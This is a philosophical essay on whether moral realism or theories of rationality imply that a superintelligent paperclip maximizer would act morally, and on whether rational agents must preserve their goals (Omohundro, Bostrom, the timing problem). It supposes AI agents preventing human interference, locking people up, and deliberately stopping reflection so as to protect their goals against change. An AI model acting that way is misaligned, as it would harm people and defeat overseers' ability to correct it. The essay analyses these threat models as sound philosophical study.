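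Realists have a particular reason to be externalists. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, sets out the main ways to escape a conflict between internalism, Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate without a separate desire, and the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. Non-cognitivists can reject the last claim, because they think moral judgements express attitudes, not beliefs. Realists need to keep it, so they usually have to give up internalism or Hume's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hume's view as probably still the dominant one, and realists who accept it will find externalism attractive.

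Dung reports that, in the PhilPapers survey, 41.18 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80 per cent towards externalism, and 16.74 per cent gave some other answer. If internalism were independent of realism, which 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards, about 27 per cent would hold both views (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks that realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true proportion lower. The argument therefore combines two popular views that relatively few metaethicists hold together.

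### Some motivation or enough

If strong internalism is true and the paperclip agent sincerely judges that killing people is wrong, then it has some motivation not to kill them, but the motivation may be very weak.

J. L. Mackie thought that objective values, if they existed, would overwhelmingly motivate anyone who knew them. His model was Plato's Form of the Good, which nobody could know without pursuing it, whatever else they wanted. On Mackie's reading, this is why Plato thought it safe to give philosopher-kings unchecked power. Mackie concluded that values this strange do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires would produce an overriding motive. Realists can accept that someone may clearly understand a moral fact and be too weak-willed to act on it.

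Häggström's version of internalism, on which moral knowledge compels action, would keep a superintelligence from having immoral goals, but it is close to the view that Mackie attributed to Plato. The internalism that philosophers defend is weaker. It implies only that the agent would have some moral motivation, which is a serious problem for the argument.

Even a weak motive could affect what the agent does. Suppose it values each batch of paperclips at 1, and its moral motive subtracts 50 from the value of any plan that kills people. If a deadly plan would produce 1,000 batches and a harmless one 990, the deadly plan is worth only 950 to the agent, so it chooses the harmless one. If the harmless plan would produce only 900, it chooses the deadly one. The usual worry is that the agent could make vastly more paperclips by harming humans than it could without harming them, and a weak motive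 is least likely to change its choice in that case.

A moral motive could also change how the agent reflects. The paperclip agent seemed unlikely to give up its goal because it had no other concern to judge that goal against. A moral motive would give it one, and the agent might come to side with that motive, as people sometimes start listening to a conscience they used to ignore. But it could just as well judge the moral motive by its desire for paperclips and decide that the motive was an obstacle.

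### The amoralist

An amoralist correctly judges what morality requires but is not moved by it at all. Externalists think that such people are possible, and Bromwich (2013) notes that their examples include psychopaths and people with depression. Strong internalists must deny that anyone is an amoralist. They accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements.

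Internalists explain this in different ways. R. M. Hare thought such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". Others think the amoralist can use moral words correctly without fully mastering moral concepts, much as someone blind from birth can correctly call tomatoes red without having seen the colour.

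Dung uses this point against Häggström's argument. Internalism is a claim about what we should count as a moral judgement, so it does not imply that anything capable of discussing ethics brilliantly will behave well. Strong internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong. Dung says this is no comfort.

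If, as Dung replies, the machine makes no genuine moral judgements, then it does not know that killing is wrong, because nobody can know something without judging it to be true. A realist who is sure that a superintelligence would know every important truth can therefore object that Dung's machine is impossible. To answer this, Dung has to show that the machine's lack of moral judgement is not a lack of intelligence. He says that on all the internalist accounts he considers, the amoralist's judgements are not moral judgements because they lack the right motivational role, which has nothing to do with how intelligent she is.

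That is plausible if we accept Hare's account. It is less plausible if we follow philosophers such as John McDowell and Margaret Little, who reject Hume's theory of motivation. They think a virtuous person's full understanding of a situation is enough to move her, so someone who remains unmoved has failed to understand something. On their view, the paperclip agent's indifference would be a cognitive failure.

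But this failure of understanding need not make the agent less dangerous. The agent could still predict how people would suffer, what they would say about it and how hard they would fight. If the missing understanding would not improve any of its predictions or plans, the agent could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. McDowell and Little would have to show that an agent without this understanding would also be bad at something it needed to make paperclips.

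### The case for expecting moral machines

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), Matthew Adelstein argues that if moral realism is true, intelligent machines would adopt good goals. He thinks a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He gives little weight to the fact that we can imagine a brilliant agent that pursues paperclips, because we can also imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is a myth, yet we would expect any real superintelligence to get evolution right. A superintelligence would also have to know a great deal of mathematics to take over the world, and if it can discover abstract truths about numbers, Adelstein sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths.

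The comparison with mathematics better supports the claim that agents would discover moral facts than the claim that they would act on them. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) also compares morality with mathematics, where humans, machines and extraterrestrials would all accept the same proof. She thinks this gives a decent chance of agreement about moral values if realism is true. She also insists that recognising an obligation is different from being forced to fulfil it, because a free agent can do wrong. This makes it hard to accept her further claim that a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values it discovered, since knowing them wouldn't guarantee that it acted on them.

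The paperclip agent also has a reason to learn mathematics and biology that it may not have to learn ethics. A mistake in calculus would ruin its factories, and a mistake about evolution would lead it to misjudge how bacteria respond to antibiotics. It is less clear how failing to learn that pleasure is good would make it worse at making paperclips.

Adelstein suggests that an agent might learn from experience what is worth pursuing. He thinks that someone who cared only about paperclips and then felt pleasure would realise that pleasure was more worth having. A machine might not be conscious, but he expects it would try to become so, just as we would want to try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens told us it was the only good thing in the universe. But we would try it because we already care about having a good life, and an agent that cares only about paperclips lacks that motive.

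The evidence from clever people is mixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, and Dung grants that this suggests a connection between intellectual ability and moral insight. This is weak evidence, though, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under Nazi laws. Adelstein concedes that some very clever people don't care about others, but says that none are indifferent to their own suffering. A superintelligence might therefore at least pursue its own pleasure. Adelstein doesn't think this would be a disaster, but if the machine needed our atoms for its pleasure, we would be no safer than if it needed them to make paperclips.

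Some defenders of the argument claim only that its conclusion is probable. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs tend to influence goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The essay allows that other motives could outweigh the moral one, so it doesn't need anything like Plato's view. But these tendencies don't establish that the conclusion is likely, because each could be weak, and intelligent agents could have more accurate beliefs on average without having more accurate beliefs about morality.

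A different argument aims only to rule out dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals. Suppose that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, and that human behaviour depends on those truths. An agent whose plans affect people must be able to predict how they will react, so it must understand the moral truths that guide them, and it will then be motivated to respect those truths. An agent could still spend its time counting grains of sand on a lifeless planet, but it could not be extremely good at turning people into paperclips. This challenges Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts, because an agent without that faculty would be worse at dealing with people.

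The argument's weak step is from predicting people to understanding morality. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids, and predict who will refuse to eat them, without believing that eating them is wrong. The paperclip agent would likewise need to know what people think is wrong, which is a fact about people that moral anti-realists can also know. The argument also fails for an agent so powerful that people's reactions don't matter.

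Intelligence might instead narrow the range of possible goals without reducing it to one. Häggström, taking up a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's goal as a point that may move as the AI reflects. The point can end up almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always ends up at the goal morality prescribes if moral knowledge compels action. It might also have a limited number of possible endpoints, some good for us and some terrible. Developers would then need to work out which starting goals lead to the good ones.

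Adelstein thinks the orthogonality thesis has about an even chance of being true. If q is the chance of disaster when intelligence does not make machines moral, and p is the chance that it does and that this prevents disaster, the overall risk is (1 − p) × q. If p is one half, a 20 per cent risk falls to 10 per cent. This is a substantial reduction, although the moral facts might themselves favour replacing humanity. Häggström, despite his doubts, accepts that the possibility of moral machines lowers the risk. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, includes the advice to proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because internalism and realism are both uncertain and the stakes are high. Someone sympathetic to Adelstein's argument could accept that advice.

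### If not caring is a failure of rationality

Dung's reply about the amoralist is aimed at philosophers who think that an unmoved agent can't be making a genuine moral judgement. A realist can drop that claim and say that the paperclip agent may sincerely judge killing to be wrong but is irrational if it doesn't care. This is conditional internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate an agent if it is rational. Pointing out that the agent might only be using moral words in inverted commas does not answer this realist, who accepts that its judgements may be genuine.

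Dung's other answer is that a superintelligence might not meet the condition of being rational. Whether this is enough depends on what rationality involves. If it includes caring about what is really worth caring about, an agent could plan very well and still be irrational. Adelstein expects a superintelligence to be rational in general, not only in its choice of means. But if rationality includes this kind of caring, his expectation needs support beyond the machine's skill at planning.

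The realist has a better argument if rationality is a matter of coherence. Suppose the agent concludes that it has decisive reason to stop making paperclips but carries on. Like a smoker who decides that she must quit and then lights another cigarette, it is acting against its own verdict about what to do. We might expect a superb reasoner to avoid such conflicts. Dung's point about what counts as a moral judgement does not undermine this argument.

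But the agent has to reach that verdict first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone might judge that it would be right to keep a promise without judging that she has a reason to keep it. The paperclip agent could accept that killing people is wrong the way a tourist accepts that chewing gum is illegal, and deny that this gives it any reason to stop. Or it might never ask what it has reason to do, and just choose the action it predicts will produce the most paperclips. Its behaviour would then conflict with none of its own verdicts. A realist who calls this agent irrational would have to show that a rational agent must have certain ends, or that wanting only paperclips is irrational in itself.

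## Does being rational require any particular ends?

Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is the usual example of someone whose ends seem irrational in themselves. Parfit (1984) rules out other explanations of what is wrong with the hedonist. When the man chooses to have an operation on a Tuesday rather than a Wednesday, he knows that it will be much more painful, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only an arbitrary part of the calendar.

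Since nobody is like this, Parfit adds cases closer to ordinary life. Many people care more about the near future than the distant future, which may be defensible. But one man in his examples cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because to him the three weeks count as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational because they treat an arbitrary line as if it mattered.

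Parfit is more tolerant of other odd desires. Some people love cold showers, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone wanting there to be parsley on the moon, which Parfit calls an excellent whim. He says that someone who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. In his view, it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. An endless supply of paperclips that nobody will ever use seems to fit that description. The goal also depends on an arbitrary line, since a wire bent slightly too far would have no value.

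Parfit considers the reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such desires. If "thinking clearly" partly means not having such desires, the reply is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. Otherwise, Parfit thinks it is hard to say whether the reply is true. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to lose interest in paperclips faces the same difficulty.

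### Coherent eccentrics

In Parfit's description, the man does mind pain once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he is content with the operation he has booked for Tuesday, and at midnight he desperately wants to cancel it. This conflict between his earlier and later preferences might be enough to make him irrational, even if indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is not irrational in itself. A better test is a man who stays indifferent throughout Tuesday as well.

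Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism appeared earlier, has also defended this more consistent man. She asks us to picture him on a Tuesday, feeling pain but detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so his choice no longer looks crazy. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), an online essay, objects that this man is just avoiding suffering, as anyone would. To test whether he discounts Tuesdays, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that would make him fully experience agony on Tuesday while believing it was Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the machine, he seems as irrational as ever.

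The essay is right that this is the purer case, but its conclusion rests on intuition. Street could agree that the man who chooses the machine is bizarre and still ask what mistake he has made. He has no false beliefs, and his preferences are coherent.

Bernard Williams's theory of internal reasons supports her. Williams argued in the 1970s that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from motives he already has could lead him to do it. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, gives the underlying thought that a reason for someone must be able to motivate that person. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a glass that contains petrol. It also includes vividly imagining what a course of action would be like. But it has to start from something the agent cares about. Williams described a man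 who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel and selfish, but if no sound deliberation would lead him to treat her better, Williams thinks he has no reason to do so.

Street accepts the most extreme version of this result. Her imagined Caligula aims only to maximise other people's suffering and is perfectly coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with, so this Caligula has reason to torture people. She denies that this makes our own moral commitments feeble, comparing them to love, which is no less compelling because chance determines whom we fall in love with. Michael Bratman replies that love's power to move us is different from its authority over us.

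If Street is right, a paperclip agent with no other values has reason to take people apart for their atoms and no reason to spare them, except when they are useful. If Parfit is right, it may be making a serious mistake. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational to do, which depends on our beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump, although he has no reason to. The two coincide for someone who knows all the relevant facts, so ignorance couldn't excuse a well-informed superintelligence. But Street and Parfit could agree about everything a coherent Caligula will do. They would expect different behaviour from a machine only if they disagreed about whether good reasoners tend to respond to reasons that don't depend on their own desires.

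Street later looked for a problem that every agent faces and that ethics solves best. Anyone who is attached to something can lose it, and she suggests that we can escape this problem by identifying with a standpoint of pure awareness, which has nothing to lose. She thinks this leads to an ethics of compassion. Her argument might appeal to a Caligula who feared losing his empire, but it is less likely to help with a paperclip-maximizing machine that isn't troubled by losing paperclips and only records a lower count.

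### From acting for reasons to valuing everyone

Constitutivists try to show that even Caligula has accepted better ends without realising it. Someone who constantly ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, and constitutivists think that acting has rules of the same kind. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, says they have to show both that the rules of agency include moral ones and that we can't help being agents. If they succeeded, they could criticise the paperclip agent without relying on independent moral facts or on a sympathy it lacks.

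Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that people can reflect. Someone who feels an urge can step back and ask whether to act on it, and then needs a reason. She thinks our reasons come from "practical identities", descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. We can question any of these. For example, falling in love with a Montague might make you think that being a Capulet doesn't matter (quoted in Baiasu (2016), *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*). But if you gave up all of them, you would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Your need for some identity comes from being human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that needs reasons. So she concludes that you must value your own humanity to act at all, and that consistency requires you to value it in everyone else.

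Critics reject both of these last steps. The first assumes that you must value whatever makes all your other values possible, but a gardener can love roses without valuing the soil for its own sake. On Baiasu's reading, people can also go on reflecting and acting without ever valuing their capacity to do so. If so, valuing humanity isn't a condition of being an agent.

Philosophers have worried even more about the step from valuing one's own power of reflection to valuing other people's. Korsgaard relies on the claim that reasons are essentially public, so that each person's reasons have force for others. Without that claim, Caligula can value his own power of reflection because it is his, and be indifferent to his victims'. Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, notes that philosophers have repeatedly criticised the claim, and tries to support Korsgaard's conclusion through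 sympathy instead.

In later work, Korsgaard argues from what it takes for an action to be one's own, an argument Pauer-Studer (2017) sets out in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*. When I choose which desire to act on, the choice has to come from me as a whole rather than from whichever desire is strongest. I therefore have to choose on some principle. Korsgaard thinks no one can will something for a single case with no implications for any other, so the principle must be universal. She identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could will as universal laws.

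A principle can be universal without being moral, though. "Always do whatever leads to the most paperclips" covers every case that could arise. Korsgaard granted in her lectures that an egoist who always promotes his own interests also acts on a law. To get from acting on a law to morality, she needs the further claims about humanity that her critics reject.

### From needing freedom to claiming a right to it

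Alan Gewirth starts from what agents need if they are to succeed. His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces to his book *Reason and Morality* (1978), runs roughly as follows:

- I act for a purpose, which I regard as good by some standard, though not necessarily a moral one.
- I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
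- I must therefore claim a right to them, which implies that other people ought not to take them away.
- I claim this right just because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has it.

A course handout from Pomona College (2021) explains how Gewirth defends the last two steps. If I deny that I have a right to freedom, I accept that I may go without it, which conflicts with my belief that I must have it. If I say that I have the right only because I am an American, I imply that I wouldn't have it otherwise, although I would need freedom just as much.

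The third step is doubtful because "I must have it" can mean either that I need it or that others ought to let me have it. A tennis player needs her opponent to miss if she is to win the point, but she doesn't think he ought to miss. In the same way, I can need freedom for everything I do without believing that anyone else has a duty to leave me free.

Even if the third step works, it gives me only what Gewirth calls a prudential right, one I claim for the sake of my own purposes. In Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, the right becomes a moral one only at the final step, when I have to grant the same right to others. Bauhn notes that this move has received much critical attention. Consistency does require me to admit that other agents have equally good grounds for their own claims. But two tennis players can each admit that the other has just as much reason to want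 to win, without acquiring a reason to lose.

The paperclip agent would need electricity, working hardware and freedom from interference. It could secure all three by predicting and stopping interference, without thinking that anyone ought to leave it alone. If it never claims a right to these things, Gewirth cannot argue that it must grant the same right to others.

### From good agents to desires to help

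*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) explains how Michael Smith tries to derive morality from an account of action that most followers of Hume would accept. On this account, an action is a movement that a belief and a desire produce together in the right way. To understand what a toaster is, you have to know roughly what makes one better than another, and Smith thinks the same is true of agents. For Smith, a good agent is very able to learn about the world and to satisfy its final desires, whatever they are, and an ideal agent has and uses both abilities fully.

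These abilities can conflict. Suppose a father wants, as an end in itself, to believe that his son is innocent. To satisfy this desire in every situation, he would have to believe it even when the evidence showed that his son was guilty, which would make him worse at learning about the world. Smith resolves the conflict by giving the ideal agent another, stronger desire not to interfere with its own reasoning. Smith concludes that any ideal agent would have this desire because it makes the agent's mind more coherent. For similar reasons, the agent would want to keep its ability to reason in the future.

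He then extends these desires to other agents. An agent can't count on reasoning well unless others leave its abilities intact and sometimes help it to keep them. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for an agent to care about its own reasoning abilities but not about the same abilities in others. He adds that an agent would still have reasons to protect its future reasoning even if it changed so much that its future self was, strictly speaking, a different person. If so, these reasons don't depend on its remaining the same person. Smith also holds that we have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want, so we all have reason to help other rational agents and not to interfere with them.

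If Smith's argument succeeded, it would be reassuring in one respect. Davis points out that each agent would have to avoid interfering with others, rather than minimize interference overall. A machine that followed this rule wouldn't take control of some people to stop them from controlling others. But the rule protects only the ability to reason and act, so it doesn't directly protect anyone from pain.

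Davis says the move from oneself to others has long been controversial. A powerful machine that relies on people not to interfere with it has a reason to want their restraint, but it could prevent interference by locking them up. Its preference for its own abilities also isn't arbitrary in the way a preference about Tuesdays is, because it will use its abilities to make paperclips and we won't use ours for that. The point about identity has a similar weakness. The paperclip agent would care about a very different successor that carried on making paperclips, but this gives it no reason to care about a stranger who wanted to do something else.

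All these derivations start from a thin description of agency and end with duties to other people. Baiasu quotes Eric Wiland, who compares philosophers who do this to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats. Samuel reports something close to a consensus that no description of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial will yield substantive morality. Street's Caligula makes this view persuasive, because he seems to deliberate, act on principle and need freedom as much as anyone, and each argument counts against him only with an added premise that he could reject.

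### Whether an agent could refuse the rules

Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that even if one of these arguments shows that agents must follow moral rules, we can still ask why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard told the shmagent that nobody can act without trying to unify himself, he could reply that he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Similarly, the rules of chess don't bind someone who moves the pieces for fun and doesn't want to play chess. Enoch concludes that the rules of agency bind only those who have an independent reason to be agents, and that constitutivists can't get that reason from the rules.

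Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess. A player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether agency is worthwhile is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone who decides on suicide acts as an agent until the end. A shmagent who argues with us therefore refutes himself, because arguing is one of the activities he says he has given up.

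Enoch replies that being unable to escape an activity doesn't show that its rules give us reasons. A prisoner who can't leave may still have no reason to respect the prison's rules. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since a parent can have reasons to care for a child without having had any reason to become a parent. But the constitutivist still has to explain why the rules of agency have that kind of authority and the rules of the prison don't.

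### Acting badly

If acting at all means following moral rules, it is hard to see how anyone could act immorally. Korsgaard answers that agency comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. Similarly, a person who acts badly is still an agent, but does a poor job of unifying himself. She also draws on Plato's *Republic*, in which a soul, like a city, can have a bad constitution and live by a principle such as honour or a tyrant's obsession.

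Pauer-Studer finds neither answer convincing. People who do terrible things often reflect carefully, make elaborate plans and show no sign of a divided mind. And if a person can freely adopt a tyrant's principle, then acting freely doesn't commit anyone to the categorical imperative, so Korsgaard's explanation of bad action undermines her argument for morality. Pauer-Studer suggests that the categorical imperative defines the practice of morality, and that someone who rejects it outright risks losing only the status of a moral agent. This view is much more plausible, but it means constitutivism can't be used against the paperclip agent, which could lose that status and still make just as many paperclips.

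### Willing power

Paul Katsafanas's version of constitutivism draws on Friedrich Nietzsche and reaches a very different conclusion. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), he argues that willing power is part of human agency. By this he means seeking out resistance and overcoming it, rather than seeking control over other people or the ability to influence outcomes, which is what "power" means elsewhere in this debate.

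Katsafanas's argument depends on the idea that human actions come from drives. An ordinary desire is satisfied when we get its object, but a drive aims at its own expression in some activity, and the object is partly an excuse for the activity. A climber could reach the summit by helicopter, and a person doing a crossword could look up the answers, but both would miss what they were after. Katsafanas thinks that such activities involve meeting and overcoming obstacles. If every action that comes from a drive aims at overcoming obstacles, we have some reason to pursue our goals in ways that challenge us, although other reasons can outweigh it.

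An obvious objection is that people often prefer things, such as brushing their teeth, to be easy. Katsafanas can reply that an aim may be present but weak. However, the weaker the aim is in ordinary actions, the less plausible it is as an essential part of action.

Someone could satisfy this aim of overcoming obstacles by composing a symphony alone. A conqueror might satisfy it too, so it doesn't rule out domination, but a ruler who had crushed all opposition would have little left to overcome. The usual fear about the paperclip agent, by contrast, is that it would want control so that nothing could resist it, and would always take the easiest route to its goal. Katsafanas's argument rests on human psychology, and a machine without such drives would have no reason to look for obstacles.

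### A planner that may not be an agent

Computer scientists call many things agents. *The word agent is ambiguous*, an online essay, notes that the word can describe whom a system works for or how much freedom it has to act without instructions. Constitutivists usually mean more. For Ferrero, an agent shapes what it does in response to its appreciation of reasons, and can ask for reasons and give them. The planner that Arbital describes only works out which action would lead to the most paperclips and then performs it, so it may do neither.

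The first step of Korsgaard's argument wouldn't apply to such a planner, because the planner never steps back from its goal and so never needs a reason to pursue it. Gewirth's argument wouldn't apply if the planner pursued its goal without regarding it as good. Williams and Street don't try to give every agent the same ends, but a planner that valued nothing might have no reasons at all in their sense, not even reasons to make paperclips. Parfit could still say that human suffering gives anything capable of responding to reasons a reason to stop. If the planner can't respond to reasons, calling it irrational makes no more sense than calling a hurricane irrational. Smith's argument is the most likely to apply, since it requires little more than beliefs and desires, but a planner with so little in common with us has even less reason to regard our abilities as like its own.

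The other arguments would apply more plausibly to a machine that did reflect. Language models already produce arguments for and against what they do, but we can't tell from this whether they act on those arguments in the way Korsgaard describes. If a machine did, and her argument were sound, it would fail by a standard it had already accepted if it cared only about paperclips, and it might notice this and change.

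Ferrero accepts that creatures indifferent to the norms of agency could exist, such as "wantons", who act on their desires without asking whether they should. He thinks they don't threaten constitutivism because they don't argue against it. That is a fair answer to a philosophical objection, but it doesn't protect anyone from a powerful wanton. Ferrero also accepts that an agent might deliberately turn itself into a wanton. A reflective paperclip agent would have a motive to do this if it expected further reflection to lead it to make fewer paperclips.

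## Does a rational agent have reason to keep its goals?

An agent that stops reflecting so that it will keep wanting paperclips is protecting its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that almost any agent would have a reason to protect its goals. Whether rationality requires this depends on what it requires of an agent that has a goal.

### Taking the means or giving up the end

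The instrumental principle says that an agent that intends an end must either intend the means it believes necessary or give up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the second option matters with the example of a man who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the principle left him no alternative to the means, it would require him to plan a murder merely because he intends to stay in power. Philosophers therefore usually apply it to the whole combination of attitudes. The man is incoherent only if he keeps the end and the belief but does not intend the means, so he can plan the murder, give up his aim of staying in power, or reconsider whether murder is the only way.

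The principle applies less often than one might expect. A student starting a doctorate knows that she won't get the degree unless she eventually submits final paperwork. She needn't yet intend to submit it, because she can trust herself to do so when the time comes. An agent that expects to lose its goal cannot trust its later self to do what the goal requires.

Philosophers disagree about whether the principle gives people reasons to act or only forbids incoherence. Suppose a man knows that he should drop his plan to kill his boss, but decides to poison the office coffee because the plan requires it. This makes him coherent, but it doesn't seem to deserve praise. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. For Raz, incoherence indicates that a person's rational capacities are working badly,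 but there may be no reason to want them to work well on a given occasion. Niko Kolodny thinks the principle only seems to have authority. In his view, when we tell someone that he is being incoherent, we are reminding him of what he already thinks he has reason to do.

Others think we do have a reason to be coherent. Jonathan Way points out that pursuing an end without intending the means wastes attention and effort, and Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself. Even if they are right, neither reason favours keeping a goal over dropping it. An agent that wanted to make paperclips but refused to build the factories it needed could stop wasting its effort either by building them or by losing interest in paperclips.

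### Korsgaard's objection to a principle that stands alone

Korsgaard doesn't think the instrumental principle could be the only principle of practical reason. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she argues that it must be possible to violate a rational principle. A man who pours himself white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has only made a factual mistake. On a simple Humean view, people who fail to take the means to their ends have either made a mistake like this or don't really want the end. On this view, someone with toothache will want to see a dentist once he understands that it would help him get what he wants, so "you ought to see a dentist" is only a prediction of what he would want if he understood his situation.

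A person can violate the instrumental principle, which requires him to take the means to his ends, only if his ends can differ from what he actually pursues. Suppose a man with toothache gets as far as the dentist's door, loses his nerve and goes home. If his end is only what he wants most at each moment, he no longer had that end once he turned round, so he didn't violate the principle. For Korsgaard, to will an end is to commit oneself to it, and this commitment has to survive some reluctance. She concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have.

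*Against All Reason* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar difficulty, arguing that reason contains no instrumental norm. Such a norm would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow but that they could also violate. The paper examines several interpretations, including Korsgaard's, and finds that none meets both conditions. It instead bases requirements to take the means to their ends on people's desires.

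This dispute affects whether we should call the paperclip agent rational, but it hardly affects what the agent will do. If Korsgaard is right and the agent has no required ends, nothing requires it to build factories. It will still build them if it always chooses the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. This distinction between what rationality requires and what an agent will do also matters when we ask whether the agent would protect its goal.

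### Gandhi and the pill

Omohundro argued in 2008 that efficient goal-directed systems would share certain subgoals whatever their main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he reasoned from microeconomic theory, and that nobody would need to program these subgoals. Bostrom's own list of such subgoals included protecting one's final goals, which he called goal-content integrity. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), his reason was that an agent is more likely to act in future to achieve its present goals if it still has them.

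The usual illustration is Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. Telling him that he would be content with the killings afterwards wouldn't change his mind, because he judges that future by what he cares about now.

This is also why the paperclip agent wouldn't ordinarily switch to preserving ecosystems. It doesn't have to think that wanting paperclips is admirable, or be attached to the goal itself.

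An agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Häggström's paperclip agent gives up its goal under threat. In both cases, the change serves the goals the agent already has. The paperclip agent gets no such benefit from changing its goal in response to a moral argument. The tendency to preserve goals may also be fairly general, since Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards it even among agents with randomly selected desires.

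### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal before she finishes unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She knows this, but spends the first day painting and never presses the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops.

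On the first day Marian has the goal and works towards it. On the second day she no longer has the goal and does nothing towards it. The authors conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is therefore usually rational. He denies only that dropping the goal is irrational, and he makes no prediction about what a superintelligence will do. Even this narrow claim would be a problem for Bostrom, who wanted to draw conclusions about almost any superintelligence, however alien, from its instrumental rationality.

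The critic who simplified the example replies that Marian is irrational when she decides, on the first day, not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she presses. The paper anticipates this "delay objection". It grants that ensuring one will later lack the means to one's end is normally irrational, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because Marian would fail to achieve her goal only after she had stopped having it.

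The critic has the stronger argument. People are instrumentally irrational when they fail to take the means to their end, which can happen long before they fail to achieve it. The principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, concerns what someone intends and believes at a single time. When Marian decides about the button, she intends to paint the wall, believes that she will finish only if she presses it, and doesn't intend to press it. This combination is incoherent whatever happens the next day. Unlike the doctoral student, she knows that she can't leave the matter to her later self.

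The authors' defence would also excuse too much. Suppose a man wants his daughter to inherit his house but can't be bothered to sign his will. By the time the house goes to someone else, he is dead and has no goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal while he has it. Yet he has plainly neglected the means to his end. The authors could say that their exception doesn't cover him, because he failed for lack of a signature, not for lack of the goal. But they justify the exception on the grounds that the failure comes after the goal has gone, and that is true of him too.

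Southan, Ward and Semler are right that the instrumental principle allows an agent to drop a goal outright, so Marian could avoid incoherence by giving up her goal before she decides about the button. But if they think the principle also permits an agent to keep a goal while knowingly letting it lapse, they are mistaken.

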